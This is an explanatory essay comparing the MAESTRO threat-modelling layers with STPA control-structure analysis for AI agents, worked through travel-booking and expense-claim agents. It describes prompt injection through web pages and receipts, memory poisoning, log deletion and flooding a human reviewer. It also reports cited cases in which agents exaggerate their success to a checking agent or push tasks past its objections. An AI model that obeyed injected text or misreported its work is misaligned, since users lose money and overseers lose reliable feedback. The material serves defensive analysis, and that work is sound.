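# Layered architectures and control structures as frames for mapping the hazards of AI agents

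## Threat catalogues, layered architectures and control structures

Layered architectures and control structures are diagrams that engineers use to find where a system could do harm. A layered architecture sorts components by function into stacked layers, and engineers, often in security, look for what could go wrong in each layer. A control structure, which comes from safety engineering, shows who gives commands to what and what information comes back. Analysts now apply both to AI agents.

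An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing a tool call (a search, a payment, some code to run) and reading the result before it chooses again. Suppose someone asks a travel agent for the cheapest train to Edinburgh on Friday morning. The model writes a call to a timetable search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the answer, three trains with their prices, to the text the model receives at its next step. The model picks the 7.30 and writes a call to the booking service. The service replies that it is holding a seat and awaiting payment, the software adds that reply to the text, and the model calls the payment tool. Each result becomes part of the input to the next choice, so a stale price at the start can lead to a wrong purchase two steps later. The model's only information about the railway comes from its training, the user's request and what the tools return.

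Many agents also have memory. In OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, this includes the earlier steps of the current run (the reasoning, the tools called, the information retrieved) and whatever the agent stores from previous runs. An error in stored memory can outlast the conversation that produced it. In one of the guide's attack scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent much like the one above until its memory records chartered flights as free. The agent then makes unauthorised bookings that bypass the payment check. This is memory poisoning, in which someone places false content in the store that an agent consults in later steps. A related threat is prompt injection, text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a line on a station's web page telling the model to book first class. The model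 receives the planted line in the same stream of text as the timetable, and OWASP traces such attacks to the "lack of separation between data and instructions".

### Threats, hazards and losses

A threat is something that an attacker might do, or a way in which a component might misbehave. Safety engineers start instead with the loss. In the standard handbook on the safety method described below, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as any outcome that stakeholders regard as unacceptable, including death, injury, a failed mission, a damaged reputation or a leak of sensitive information. Between threat and loss they place the hazard, a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. Their example is a release of radioactive material from a nuclear power plant. Whether the release kills anyone depends on the wind and on where people live, which the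 plant's engineers cannot control, so the hazard is defined as the release, which they can.

For the travel agent, the loss might be the user's money. The hazard is that the system commits the user to a journey they did not ask for. The threat could be the planted line on the station's page, the poisoned pricing rule, or a model that misreads a date.

A threat catalogue is a published list of attacks and failures. OWASP's entry on tool misuse, for example, describes attackers who use deceptive prompts to make an agent abuse tools it has permission to use. This is hardly a hazard for the travel agent if it can only search timetables. If it can pay, the hazard depends on who can write text that the model will read, whether anything checks the amount before the money moves, and whether the user hears about the purchase in time to cancel it. A catalogue cannot include these details because they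 differ from one system to the next, so the analyst needs a frame, a diagram of the particular system on which to place the entry.

Leveson and Thomas hold that a hazard should describe a state of the whole system. "Brake failure" does not qualify, because it names a component and a cause. By that standard, nearly every entry in a threat catalogue is a possible cause of hazards, and someone still has to work out which hazards it could cause.

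### The OWASP lists

OWASP, an open community that publishes free security guidance, maintains two widely used catalogues for agents. The longer one, released on 17 February 2025, lists fifteen threats, T1 to T15: memory poisoning, tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, cascading hallucinations, goal manipulation, misaligned and deceptive behaviour, untraceable actions, identity spoofing, overwhelming the human in the loop, unexpected code execution, poisoned communication between agents, rogue agents, human attacks on multi-agent systems, and manipulation of the human user. A version from December 2025 adds two more, on the protocols between agents and on the supply chain. In the same month OWASP issued a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which according to OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors and on reviewers from bodies such as the US standards institute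 NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the ten as lessons from real events and name an incident for six of them. The incident for the first entry, agent goal hijack, is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data. The four without a named incident are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and the exploitation of human trust. Three of those four concern what passes between components, or between an agent and a person.

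The fifteen original entries are of different kinds. Memory poisoning is an attack, while misaligned behaviour needs no attacker. Untraceability is a lack of logs good enough to reconstruct what the agent did, and overwhelming the human in the loop is something that happens to a person. A numbered list cannot show that these last two both concern information going to the people in charge, while memory poisoning concerns information going to the agent.

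OWASP's guide includes a diagram of a reference architecture, which OWASP calls a "canvas" for threat models. It shows an application, one or more models, tools, long-term storage and other data sources. OWASP does not prescribe a threat-modelling method. It argues that methods can put off newcomers and advises practitioners to pick one that suits their organisation, though it singles out MAESTRO for agents.

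### MAESTRO: seven layers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) on its website on 6 February 2025. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) begins with the shortcomings of older methods, particularly STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang grants that STRIDE is easy to apply and a solid place to start, but argues that it has no category for attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data. Huang also argues that it handles autonomous behaviour poorly and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents.

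Poisoning training data is a form of tampering, so an analyst using STRIDE could find it, although STRIDE does not specifically prompt them to look for it. The complaint about autonomy is stronger. STRIDE's six categories all describe security violations, and an agent that uses its own valid permissions to pursue the wrong goal need not commit any of them. Huang's example is a trading agent whose corrupted goal leads it to maximise losses, but an agent can also drift from its purpose without any attacker.

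MAESTRO divides the technology around an agent into seven layers, each a group of components with a similar function, and lists threats for each layer.

| Layer | What it holds | Some of the listed threats | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Business applications, users, marketplaces of agents | Agent impersonation; tool misuse; false entries in an agent registry | 13 |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all other layers, including AI security agents | Poisoned data for security agents; evasion of security agents | 7 |
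| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, monitoring, logs | Manipulated benchmarks; poisoned monitoring data; leaks through logs | 6 |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Cloud or local machines | Compromised container images; hijacked computing resources | 6 |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious library code; attacks through unchecked input | 6 |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores, retrieval pipelines | Data tampering; data theft; compromised retrieval | 6 |
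| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | Adversarial examples; model stealing; hidden backdoors | 6 |

MAESTRO lists 50 threats in total, but fewer distinct ones. Denial of service appears in four layers, and model theft appears in three under slightly different names. Data poisoning appears in layers 1 and 2, and in both it means interference with training data. This repetition has some use, because the people who run the data stores and the people who run the servers may never read each other's lists, but it also means that a long MAESTRO worksheet is not necessarily thorough.

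Layer 7 includes tool misuse and goal manipulation, which are highly specific to agents, alongside fake reviews and pricing tricks. None of the 50 entries is called memory poisoning. An analyst would probably, and correctly, file the travel agent's false pricing rule under data tampering in layer 2. No layer covers the human who approves an agent's action. People in that role appear later, in a set of eight common designs for agent systems, where Huang warns that an attacker could manipulate human input to skew what the agent learns.

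Huang then adds five cross-layer threats, which start in one layer and do harm in another:

- supply chain attacks, where a component such as a library carries the compromise upward;
- lateral movement, where an intruder in one layer uses that access to reach the next;
- privilege escalation, where rights gained in one layer open up others;
- data leakage, where one layer exposes data that belongs to another;
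- goal misalignment cascades, where one agent's corrupted goal spreads to the agents it deals with.

A worked example shows the intended reasoning. An attacker exploits a weakness in the container infrastructure (layer 4), gains access to a running agent, and uses that access to write malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2). That data then poisons the next update of the model (layer 1). The example ends there, but the corrupted model presumably goes back into service, acts, and writes new data into the same store, which would turn the chain into a loop.

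The method has six steps. The analyst breaks the system down by layer, noting the agents' capabilities, goals and interactions; tailors each layer's list of threats to the system; looks for threats that cross layers; rates every threat by likelihood and impact; plans mitigations; and puts them in place and keeps monitoring. Interactions come up in the first and third steps, and a careful analyst may well draw them as arrows. But the method does not require this, and it does not distinguish arrows that carry commands from those that carry information about what happened.

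### STPA: commands and feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of accidents in which no component failed. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground. The touchdown sensors in its legs also produced false signals while the legs were unfolding. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. More reliable parts would not have prevented the loss, because the fault lay in how the parts worked together. STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem and looks for inadequate control as well as component failures.

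The basic unit of a control structure is a loop. A controller issues control actions, which are commands that change what a process or another controller does. The controlled process responds, and the controller receives feedback about its state. The controller contains a control algorithm, which selects the commands, and a process model, which represents the process. The contents of the process model are called beliefs, even when the controller is a brake computer. In an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a process model is what the current text and stored notes imply about the state of the world, such as that a seat is on hold or that the user has not yet paid.

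A control structure stacks such loops in order of authority, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A component in the middle is a controller to those below it and a controlled process to those above. In the travel example, the user directs the agent, which directs the booking and payment services. The diagram is functional, so an arrow means that a command or a piece of information can pass, whatever the physical connection. A downward arrow does not mean that the command will be obeyed, and the analysis has to allow for this. Pilots, for example, sometimes disregard air traffic control for good reasons.

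STPA has four steps.

**To define the purpose of the analysis**, the analyst and the stakeholders list the losses, then the hazards that lead to them, and invert each hazard into a constraint. For example, the hazard that the system commits the user to an unrequested journey becomes the constraint that it must not do so. Leveson and Thomas advise grouping hazards when there are more than about seven to ten.

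In the handbook's procedure for modelling the **control structure**, the analyst starts with each controller's responsibilities, works out what information it needs to meet them, and then identifies the feedback that would supply that information. An aircraft's brake unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. The procedure applies directly to AI agents. The travel agent has to pay exactly once for each trip, so it needs the payment service to confirm whether a payment has gone through. If the diagram has an arrow marked "pay" going down and no arrow coming back, the analyst has found a gap without needing to consider an attacker.

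**Identifying unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types. The handbook's examples concern an automatic brake controller, but the travel agent's commands can be unsafe in the same four ways.

| Type | Brake controller, from Leveson and Thomas | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not brake during the landing roll, although armed | Does not cancel the old ticket when the user changes the date |
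| Given | Brakes during a normal take-off | Pays when the user asked only for a price |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Brakes too late after touchdown | Pays before the user has confirmed the date |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Stops holding the seat before the payment clears |

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, with subtypes for commands that carry a quantity or direction (too much, too little, the wrong way). Most of an agent's commands carry such details (an amount, a recipient, a file path), so the subtypes deserve more attention here than they get in introductory examples about brakes. A full statement of a UCA names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because commands such as braking and paying are unsafe only in some contexts;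 engineers would not have included a command that was unsafe in all of them. The context must also be the true state of affairs. "The agent pays when the user has already paid" is a proper UCA, but "The agent pays because it thinks that the user has not paid" includes an explanation, which belongs to the last step.

**Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst now asks why the unsafe command would occur, or why a safe command would go wrong on its way. The loop can fail in five places. Take a user who ends up paying twice for the same train:

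- *The controller.* Its instructions tell the agent to retry any call that does not return "success", and the payment service returned "accepted".
- *The process model.* The confirmation arrived, but the agent condensed its notes and dropped the line that recorded it.
- *The feedback.* The confirmation never came, or came after the agent had already tried again.
- *The control path.* The agent sent one command and the network delivered it twice.
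- *The controlled process.* The payment service received one command and charged the card twice.

In the last two cases the agent gave a single, correct command, but the user still lost the money. An analysis of only the agent's decisions would miss both cases.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, makes this step more rigorous. The analyst first separates cases in which the controller received adequate feedback and still gave the unsafe command from cases in which the feedback was inadequate. The analyst then checks, as with commands, whether feedback was absent, wrong, badly timed, or cut off too soon. On the Polar Lander, the UCA was the command to disable the thrusters while the craft was in the air. The controller gave this command because its process model had the craft on the ground. The model was wrong because the vibration of the unfolding legs had produced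 a touchdown signal in flight.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison with traditional techniques such as fault trees, it found all the scenarios the others found and many more. A more important limitation is that the older techniques are designed to find failures and deviations along a chain of events, so the comparisons provide little evidence of how STPA would perform against a layered threat model.

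The handbook acknowledges that a control structure does not normally capture physical relationships, such as two components being close enough for a fire to spread between them. The software equivalent would be an agent and its monitor running on the same server. The control structure shows them as separate boxes joined by an arrow, but an intruder on that server has access to both. An analyst using MAESTRO would expect to look for this problem in layer 4.

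### Attacks as causes: STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec is the form of STPA that counts deliberate attacks among the causes of unsafe control. The control structure and the unsafe control actions stay the same, and the losses in STPA could already include leaks. For example, *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) analyses a pump that lets hospital patients dose themselves with painkillers, and lists both an opioid overdose and the disclosure of patient information to unauthorised parties as hazards. The attacker comes in only at the fourth step, where the analyst also asks at each point in the loop whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the control algorithm, or could inject, spoof, tamper with or intercept the feedback or command.

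For the aircraft, Leveson and Thomas add causes such as spoofed wheel-speed readings and an injected command that switches the brakes to a mode in which they ignore the controller. For the travel agent, the second payment could come from a forged message that the first had failed. The forged message and the lost confirmation lead to the same unsafe command, and requiring the payment service to refuse duplicates would prevent the second payment in either case. Defenders control the design of their system but know rather little about who will attack it, so a constraint that works regardless of the cause is more useful than a guess about motives. This is the main argument for considering attackers so late in the analysis.

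However, how well an analyst can say what an adversary could do to a piece of feedback depends on their knowledge of attacks. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection may list only "false timetable", without realising that the timetable could also contain instructions to the agent. A threat catalogue supplies that knowledge, but STPA-Sec has no catalogue of its own for language models.

Prompt injection is also awkward to draw, because a search result is feedback, shown as an upward arrow, but an instruction hidden in it acts like a command, which is shown as a downward arrow. Leveson and Thomas do allow for borderline cases. They write that the power to trigger a response does not amount to control, and that an analyst who labels a command as feedback will usually find the same scenario one step later, when examining what could be wrong with the feedback. The mistake therefore need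 not ruin the analysis, but the difficulty of drawing the arrow is still informative because it marks a place where someone with no authority over the agent can in practice direct it.

### Two tests of exposure

Whether an analyst finds a hazard can depend more on skill and care than on the diagram. A fair comparison of frames therefore has to look at what each one requires its user to do, and two tests can be used for this.

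A frame exposes a feedback path if it requires the analyst to draw the path and ask what happens when the feedback is missing, late or false. Naming a threat to data along the path is not enough. For example, MAESTRO's entry on poisoned monitoring data covers false feedback and describes how it can hide incidents from a security team. It does not require the analyst to draw the path from the monitor to the person who reads its output, or to consider a report that is accurate but an hour late.

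A frame exposes an unsafe control action if it requires the analyst to specify the command and the context in which it does harm. The label "tool misuse" leaves out both. An analyst who instead writes "the agent pays when the user has already paid" includes both, in enough detail for an engineer to write a test quickly.

Both tests are worded in terms of control, which favors STPA. A frame should also get credit for finding hazards such as a stolen model or a malicious container image, which may involve no unsafe command by the agent, but neither test measures this.

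## An expense agent analysed with both frames

Companies that repay staff for meals and travel have to check many claims, and an agent can do most of the checking. It reads the claim and the receipt, looks up the expense policy, pays small claims and passes the others to a human reviewer. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) uses MAESTRO's layers to apply OWASP's threat list to whole systems, and such an agent is one of its three case studies. An open playbook for MAESTRO builds on the guide and works through the case in more detail. The case has only one agent, despite the guide's title, but according to the playbook all seven MAESTRO layers also apply to single agents.

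The agent looks up expense policy using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the policy documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a vector database. When someone claims for a client dinner, the software finds passages whose numbers are close to the claim's and adds them to the model's input. The search ranks passages by similarity alone, so it can return a rule that is no longer in force.

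### The agent in seven layers

Most of the findings below come from MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, a chapter of the playbook. The finding about the disrupted payment system comes from *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a summary of the guide by the consultancy Elevate. The playbook's checklist puts dependencies like the payment system in layer 7.

| Layer | Part of the expense system | What the analysis found |
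|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Employees; outside approval and payment systems | An attacker disrupts a payment system that the agent depends on |
| 6. Security and compliance | The policy engine, which sets each user's limits | The engine applies a default policy instead of the department's own |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The human reviewer; logs | A compromised agent deletes selected log entries and leaves the rest |
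| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers; the agent's service account | The account's credentials end up in a code repository |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The workflow; tools for approving claims | The agent goes from gathering data to approval without validating the claim |
| 2. Data operations | Policy documents; the vector database | The agent applies an outdated policy; an employee words a claim so that the search returns a lenient passage |
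| 1. Foundation models | The language model | The model approves a receipt once and flags the same receipt the next time |

Huang's original layers left out the reviewer, who now belongs in layer 5 with the logs and dashboards. MAESTRO's questions for that layer include whether people can meaningfully oversee as many decisions as an agent makes.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* also models the expense agent directly from its numbered list of threats, without layers. That model covers nine of the threats, and every example involves an attacker or a compromised agent. In one, a fraudster keeps submitting slightly altered false claims until the agent treats them as normal. In another, a malformed invoice leads the agent to email customer records to an outsider. By contrast, four of the playbook's findings need no attacker: the inconsistent approvals, the outdated policy, the skipped validation and the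 wrong default. The layers probably explain some of this difference, because an analyst who examines a system part by part will find ordinary defects as well as attacks.

OWASP's nine threats for this agent also leave out cascading hallucination, in which a model's false statement spreads and leads to further errors, although it is on the numbered list. The playbook ranks a chain that starts with a hallucination as the most dangerous pattern in the case, and MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* follows that chain step by step.

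While reasoning about a claim, the model invents a "section 4.2.1" under which expenses below $1,000 need no receipt. The real policy requires a receipt for anything over $25. This agent saves its notes in the same store that it searches for policy. The next time it looks up the rules on receipts, the search returns the invented rule, with nothing to distinguish it from a genuine document. An employee then claims $950 without a receipt. The agent finds that the claim complies with policy and calls the approval tool correctly, and the company pays.

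The playbook concludes that no review of a single layer would have found the whole chain. A layer 1 reviewer would record hallucination as a general risk, a layer 2 reviewer would guard the database against outsiders, and a layer 3 reviewer would confirm that the agent called the right tool with valid inputs. This slightly understates what a layer 2 review would cover. The playbook's first question for that layer is what data feeds the retrieval system, and a complete answer would include the agent's own notes.

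The playbook also says that a human who had to approve every expense claim would catch the false rule on its first use. That depends on what the approval screen shows. If it shows the claim next to the passage that the agent retrieved, the two will match, and the human may not notice that the rule is false.

### The agent as a control structure

The STPA analysis from here on is an original worked example, not a published study, and its figures are assumptions:

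- The company receives 200 claims a day, of which 170 are for $500 or less.
- The agent can pay up to $500 on its own. The payment service refuses anything larger without the reviewer's approval.
- The reviewer can check 40 claims a day, which covers the 30 large ones and leaves room for ten small ones that look doubtful.
- Before it pays, the agent asks a separate program whether the company has already paid the same claim. The answer usually takes two seconds but can take 90 at the end of the month, and the agent's software waits only 30.
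- When the agent escalates a claim, it puts the claim on hold for up to five working days. If the reviewer has not decided by then, the claim goes back to the agent.
- The finance manager gets a report of the agent's payments every morning.

The company can lose money, and so can its employees, who have already paid for the dinner or the train. The company can also lose control of confidential records. Three hazards lead to these losses:

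- **H-1:** The company pays money that its policy does not allow.
- **H-2:** A valid claim is still unpaid after ten working days.
- **H-3:** Someone with no right to confidential records has access to them.

H-2 is easy to forget in a security review, but without it the safest expense agent would be one that never paid anybody.

| Controller | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
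| Finance manager | Change policy; suspend or resume the agent | Morning report of payments |
| Reviewer | Approve or reject a claim on hold | The claim, the receipt and the agent's summary |
| Agent | Pay a claim; escalate a claim | The claim and receipt; the result of the duplicate check; payment status |

The agent has no authority over the reviewer, so "escalate" is a command to the claims queue, which holds the claim and puts it on the reviewer's list. The reviewer receives the claim as feedback.

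Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing a control structure can make flaws obvious, and this one has three. They warn of confusion over responsibility when two controllers share a process, and here both the agent and the reviewer can have a claim paid. The reviewer may assume that the agent has compared the receipt with the policy, while whoever wrote the agent's instructions may have assumed that the reviewer would catch anything odd. If the reviewer approves a claim just as its hold runs out, it could be paid twice.

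The path for policy changes has a different flaw. The manager's changes reach the agent through the document store, and the agent also writes its notes there, so it can change its own policy. This is the flaw behind the invented section 4.2.1. An analyst using the playbook finds it by tracing a false statement forward from the model. In the control structure, it appears as a second source for a command that only the manager should issue, provided that the analyst knows about the notes and draws the arrow.

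The last flaw is that the manager gets feedback only once a day. If the agent begins to accept false claims just after the morning report, it could pay 170 of them at up to $500 each, for a total of up to $85,000, before the manager has any reason to suspend it.

### Four commands, sixteen questions

The full analysis would cover every command, including the reviewer's. Four are enough to show the method, and each is checked against the four types of UCA.

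| Command | Missing | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | The agent does not pay a valid claim of $500 or less (H-2) | The agent pays a claim that policy forbids (H-1). The agent pays one part of a larger expense that an employee has split to stay under $500 (H-1) | The agent pays before the duplicate check has returned (H-1) | None, because a payment has no duration |
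| **Escalate** | The agent does not escalate a small claim with an unreadable receipt (H-1, H-2) | The agent escalates claims that policy plainly allows when the reviewer already has a full day's work waiting (H-2) | The agent escalates a doubtful claim after paying it (H-1) | The agent's hold on a claim runs out before the reviewer has decided (H-1, H-2) |
| **Change policy** | The manager does not change the policy after the company bans a type of expense (H-1) | The manager adds a rule that contradicts one still in the store (H-1, H-2) | The manager tightens a rule before the agent has settled claims from the period of the old one (H-2) | The manager leaves a temporary exception in place after the event it was for (H-1) |
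| **Suspend** | The manager does not suspend the agent while it is paying claims that policy forbids (H-1) | The manager suspends the agent while it is working properly and the reviewer cannot take over its claims (H-2) | The manager suspends the agent a day after it started paying forbidden claims (H-1) | The manager ends the suspension while a false rule is still in the store (H-1) |

One of the sixteen questions has no answer and another has two, so there are sixteen UCAs. Half of them are commands by the finance manager. An analysis of only the agent, which is the new and unpredictable part of the system, would have missed these.

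Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to write down a UCA even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail or may not cover the case. For example, the $500 limit stops a single improper payment of $1,200, but an employee can get past it by splitting the bill into three claims of $400.

None of the sixteen UCAs leads to H-3, the exposure of confidential records. STPA requires the analyst to trace every UCA to a hazard, and following those links backwards shows which hazards have no UCA. H-3 has none because the list of commands is incomplete. The agent in OWASP's example leaks customer records through its email tool, so "send email" has to be a fifth command, with its own row of four questions. The method doesn't guarantee that an analyst will notice the omission, since the table would have no visible gap if the analyst had also forgotten H-3.

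An employee's phone loses its connection and submits the same $60 taxi receipt twice. It is the last day of the month, and the duplicate check takes 90 seconds. The agent's software times out after 30 seconds and adds an empty result to the model's input. The model interprets this as no duplicates, and the agent pays the second claim. The check returns the correct answer a minute later, after the payment has gone through. The check worked, the payment service correctly carried out its instruction, and even a perfect model could not have determined from an empty result whether the search had finished. The remedy is for the payment service to refuse any claim that lacks the reference number of a completed check. Employees would then wait a little longer for their money at the end of each month.

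**The expired hold.** Suppose the manager reads about fraud elsewhere and changes the policy to make the agent more careful. The agent now escalates 30 doubtful small claims a day instead of ten. With the 30 large claims, the reviewer receives 60 a day but can check only 40, so the backlog grows by 20 a day. After ten working days it reaches 200 claims, or five days' work, and holds on claims start to expire before the reviewer gets to them. From then on, about 20 claims a day go back to the agent unread. The agent can pay the small ones, even though it escalated them because it found them doubtful. It cannot pay the large ones, so the people who filed them keep waiting.

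So an instruction to be more careful leads to payments that nobody has reviewed. An attacker could produce the same result faster. In OWASP's example, a prompt injection makes the agent escalate thousands of trivial requests until tired reviewers approve fraudulent ones without reading them. At 40 reviews a day, clearing even one thousand requests would take 25 working days. Much the same defence applies in both cases. The agent and the manager need to know how long the queue is, and an expired hold must never count as approval.

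The manager sees strange payments in the morning report, suspends the agent, and has an engineer correct its instructions. The agent restarts at noon, which is too early because the invented rule is still in the document store, and the next search for "receipts" retrieves it again. The manager received feedback about the payments but not about the contents of the store.

### Eight threats on both diagrams

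The next table shows where eight threats fall on each diagram. A container image (seventh row) is a packaged copy of a program that a server loads and runs.

| Threat | MAESTRO layer | Place in the control structure | UCA it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 2, and also 1 if the memory is used in training | The store of policy and notes, between manager and agent | The agent pays a claim that policy forbids |
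| Tool misuse | 3 | A command from the agent to a tool | The agent emails customer records to an outsider |
| Cascading hallucination | 3, though the chain runs through 1, 2 and 3 | The agent's notes, on their way back to it as policy | The manager ends a suspension while the false rule is still in the store |
| Goal manipulation | 3 in the playbook, 1 in Elevate's summary | The receipt, which is feedback but carries an instruction | The agent pays before the duplicate check has returned |
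| Repudiation | 5 | The morning report to the manager | The manager does not suspend the agent while it is paying forbidden claims |
| Overwhelming the human reviewer | 5 | The claims queue, as feedback to the reviewer | The agent escalates permitted claims when the reviewer has a full day's work waiting |
| Compromised container image | 4 | The whole box of the agent | Any of the agent's UCAs |
| Model theft | 1 | The box of the agent, but no arrow | None directly |

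The entries for goal manipulation show how much the layers leave to judgement. OWASP's example is a receipt with hidden text that makes the agent put speed above security. The attack arrives in a document, alters the model's reasoning and takes effect through the workflow, so it could be assigned to layer 1, 2 or 3, and analysts need a rule for choosing. In the control structure, the receipt has only one place. It is also fairly clear that the agent's unsafe action would be to pay without waiting for the check.

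Repudiation and the overwhelmed reviewer both belong to layer 5, but they affect different people. An attacker who deletes log entries keeps the finance manager, the only person who can suspend the agent, from learning that something is wrong. An attacker who floods the queue gives the reviewer, who can only approve or reject single claims, too much to read. Hiring a second reviewer could improve layer 5 considerably but would not address the deleted entries.

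As with the travel agent's double payment, a single constraint can cover several causes. If separate software has to confirm that a claim over $25 comes with a receipt, the agent cannot act on section 4.2.1, wherever that rule came from. In its case studies, the playbook similarly advises companies to enforce preventive controls outside the language model, because the model may not comply. The layers are more useful for dividing up the repairs. The teams that maintain the vector database, the servers and the logs can each work on the findings for their own layer, whereas a UCA such as "the agent pays a claim that policy forbids" is not the responsibility of any particular team.

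### What a careful MAESTRO user would find

A fair comparison with STPA has to include MAESTRO's step for threats that cross layers, as well as the layers themselves. In the playbook, the MAESTRO process has ten phases. An analyst maps the components and data flows, examines each point where data or control passes between zones with different levels of trust, and follows the important assets from creation to deletion. In the cross-layer step, the analyst then checks for seven known patterns and does open-ended searches for privilege escalation, chains of trust and cascading failures.

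A careful user would certainly find the invented rule, which is the first of the seven patterns. The last is the overloaded reviewer, and the playbook's version needs no attacker, because the agent produces more decisions than people can read and they start to approve without looking. The user would also get a useful warning about late suspension, since the playbook's mitigation advice says human detection is too slow for highly autonomous agents and recommends automatic circuit breakers. To arrive at the $85,000 figure, the user would still have to ask how often the manager receives a report.

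MAESTRO would probably miss the problem with the duplicate check, although the case study includes a similar one, in which an agent skips the validation step. A sensible engineer would respond to that by making the step compulsory. In the taxi example, however, the agent did call the duplicate check, as the log would show, but the payment went through before the check returned its answer. The playbook lists seven properties to verify wherever data or control crosses a boundary: authentication, authorisation, input validation, output encoding, encryption, rate limits and logging. The duplicate check could pass on all seven and still return its answer too late.

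The early restart and the expired hold would be even harder to find with the playbook. It lists rollback and circuit breakers among the ways to recover from an attack, but has no step for establishing what must be true before the agent restarts. To find the expired hold, the analyst would have to connect the reviewer's capacity with a timer in the claims queue, and then with the agent's power to pay. An experienced analyst might well make that connection, and the search for cascading failures could lead to it, whereas an STPA user would reach it by filling in a cell of the analysis table.

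The playbook offers the start of a remedy by including control signals, along with data and credentials, among the assets to trace through the system. However, the inventory that follows lists sensitive data, business logic, model assets, operational data and the agent's state, but not control signals. An analyst who added "pay" and "suspend" to the inventory, and recorded when each was sent and what came back, would have most of a control structure.

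Outside criticism of OWASP's guide points in a similar direction. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, identify seventeen gaps in its treatment of systems with several agents. They classify ten as not covered and seven as partly covered. Some are attacks, such as hidden backdoors that let copies of a model coordinate. But several are failures of control or feedback among agents that nobody has compromised:

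- A planning agent forces a task through over the objections of the agent that checks it.
- An agent that carries out tasks exaggerates its success to the checking agent, to avoid having its work undone.
- A security filter cleans up a message and removes context that the recipient needed.

The expense agent could report in its summary that it has matched the receipt to the claim when it has not, and a reviewer with 40 claims to get through could easily believe it. In a control structure this is false feedback, which an analyst would find when asking why the reviewer might approve a forbidden claim.

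Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also object that the guide treats hallucinations as isolated events. The story in section 4.2.1 partly answers this objection because it follows one hallucination through a database to a payment, though not from one agent to another. They propose adding the missing threats to the list. That would help with these seventeen threats, but a team with a new kind of workflow would still depend on someone having listed the particular way that workflow fails.

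One weakness of this comparison is that the same analysis produced both sets of findings, and the answers to one were already known when the other was judged. The comparison can show which questions each procedure requires analysts to ask, but trials would be needed to measure how often working analysts would overlook the late check.

### Stolen models and shared machines

None of the sixteen UCAs describes theft of the model, because the agent still receives accurate feedback and gives correct commands after a thief copies it. The analyst can extend STPA to cover theft by counting a leak as a loss and adding the hazard that an outsider has a copy of the model. The control structure then needs an administrator who grants and revokes access to the model's files, and those two commands have their own UCAs. But the analyst has to think of theft first, because nothing in a diagram of claims and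 payments suggests it.

MAESTRO covers model stealing, which is on the playbook's checklist for layer 1. The asset inventory includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its fine-tuning data and the written instructions that govern the agent. One of the first questions about layer 1 is whether the company hosts the model or rents access to it. A company that rents has no weights to lose, but someone could still steal its instructions.

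Theft can also lead to an unsafe command later. With a copy of the model and its instructions, a fraudster could test forged receipts until one passed, and submit only that one. The company's agent would then pay a claim that policy forbids. The tests would not appear in the company's logs, because they would run on somebody else's computer.

A compromised container image is difficult for a different reason. Whoever controls the image controls everything the agent does, so the threat maps to every UCA in the agent's rows and the mapping doesn't show the analyst where to look. The useful questions are who built the image, who signed it and whether the server verifies the signature before running it. The playbook's checklist for layer 4 includes code signing, but an STPA user would have to know about it already or extend the diagram to the people and programs that build the software.

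Shared infrastructure is the more serious problem, because it can undermine conclusions that the STPA analysis has already reached. Suppose that the expense system uses a message broker, a program that passes messages between other programs. The broker carries answers from the duplicate check, payment records for the morning report and the manager's command to suspend the agent. The agent sends its payments directly to the payment service. One night the broker's disk fills up and it stops delivering messages. The agent gets no answers about duplicates, takes this to mean that there are none, and keeps paying. The morning report repeats the previous day's figures. A complaint from the accounts department eventually alerts the manager, who tries to suspend the agent, but the broker doesn't deliver the command.

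An analyst working through the UCAs would find all three failures, since missing feedback and undelivered commands are standard causes in STPA. But the failures would appear in three separate scenarios, and the analyst could reasonably name the suspend command as the backup for a failed duplicate check, because the two have nothing in common on the diagram.

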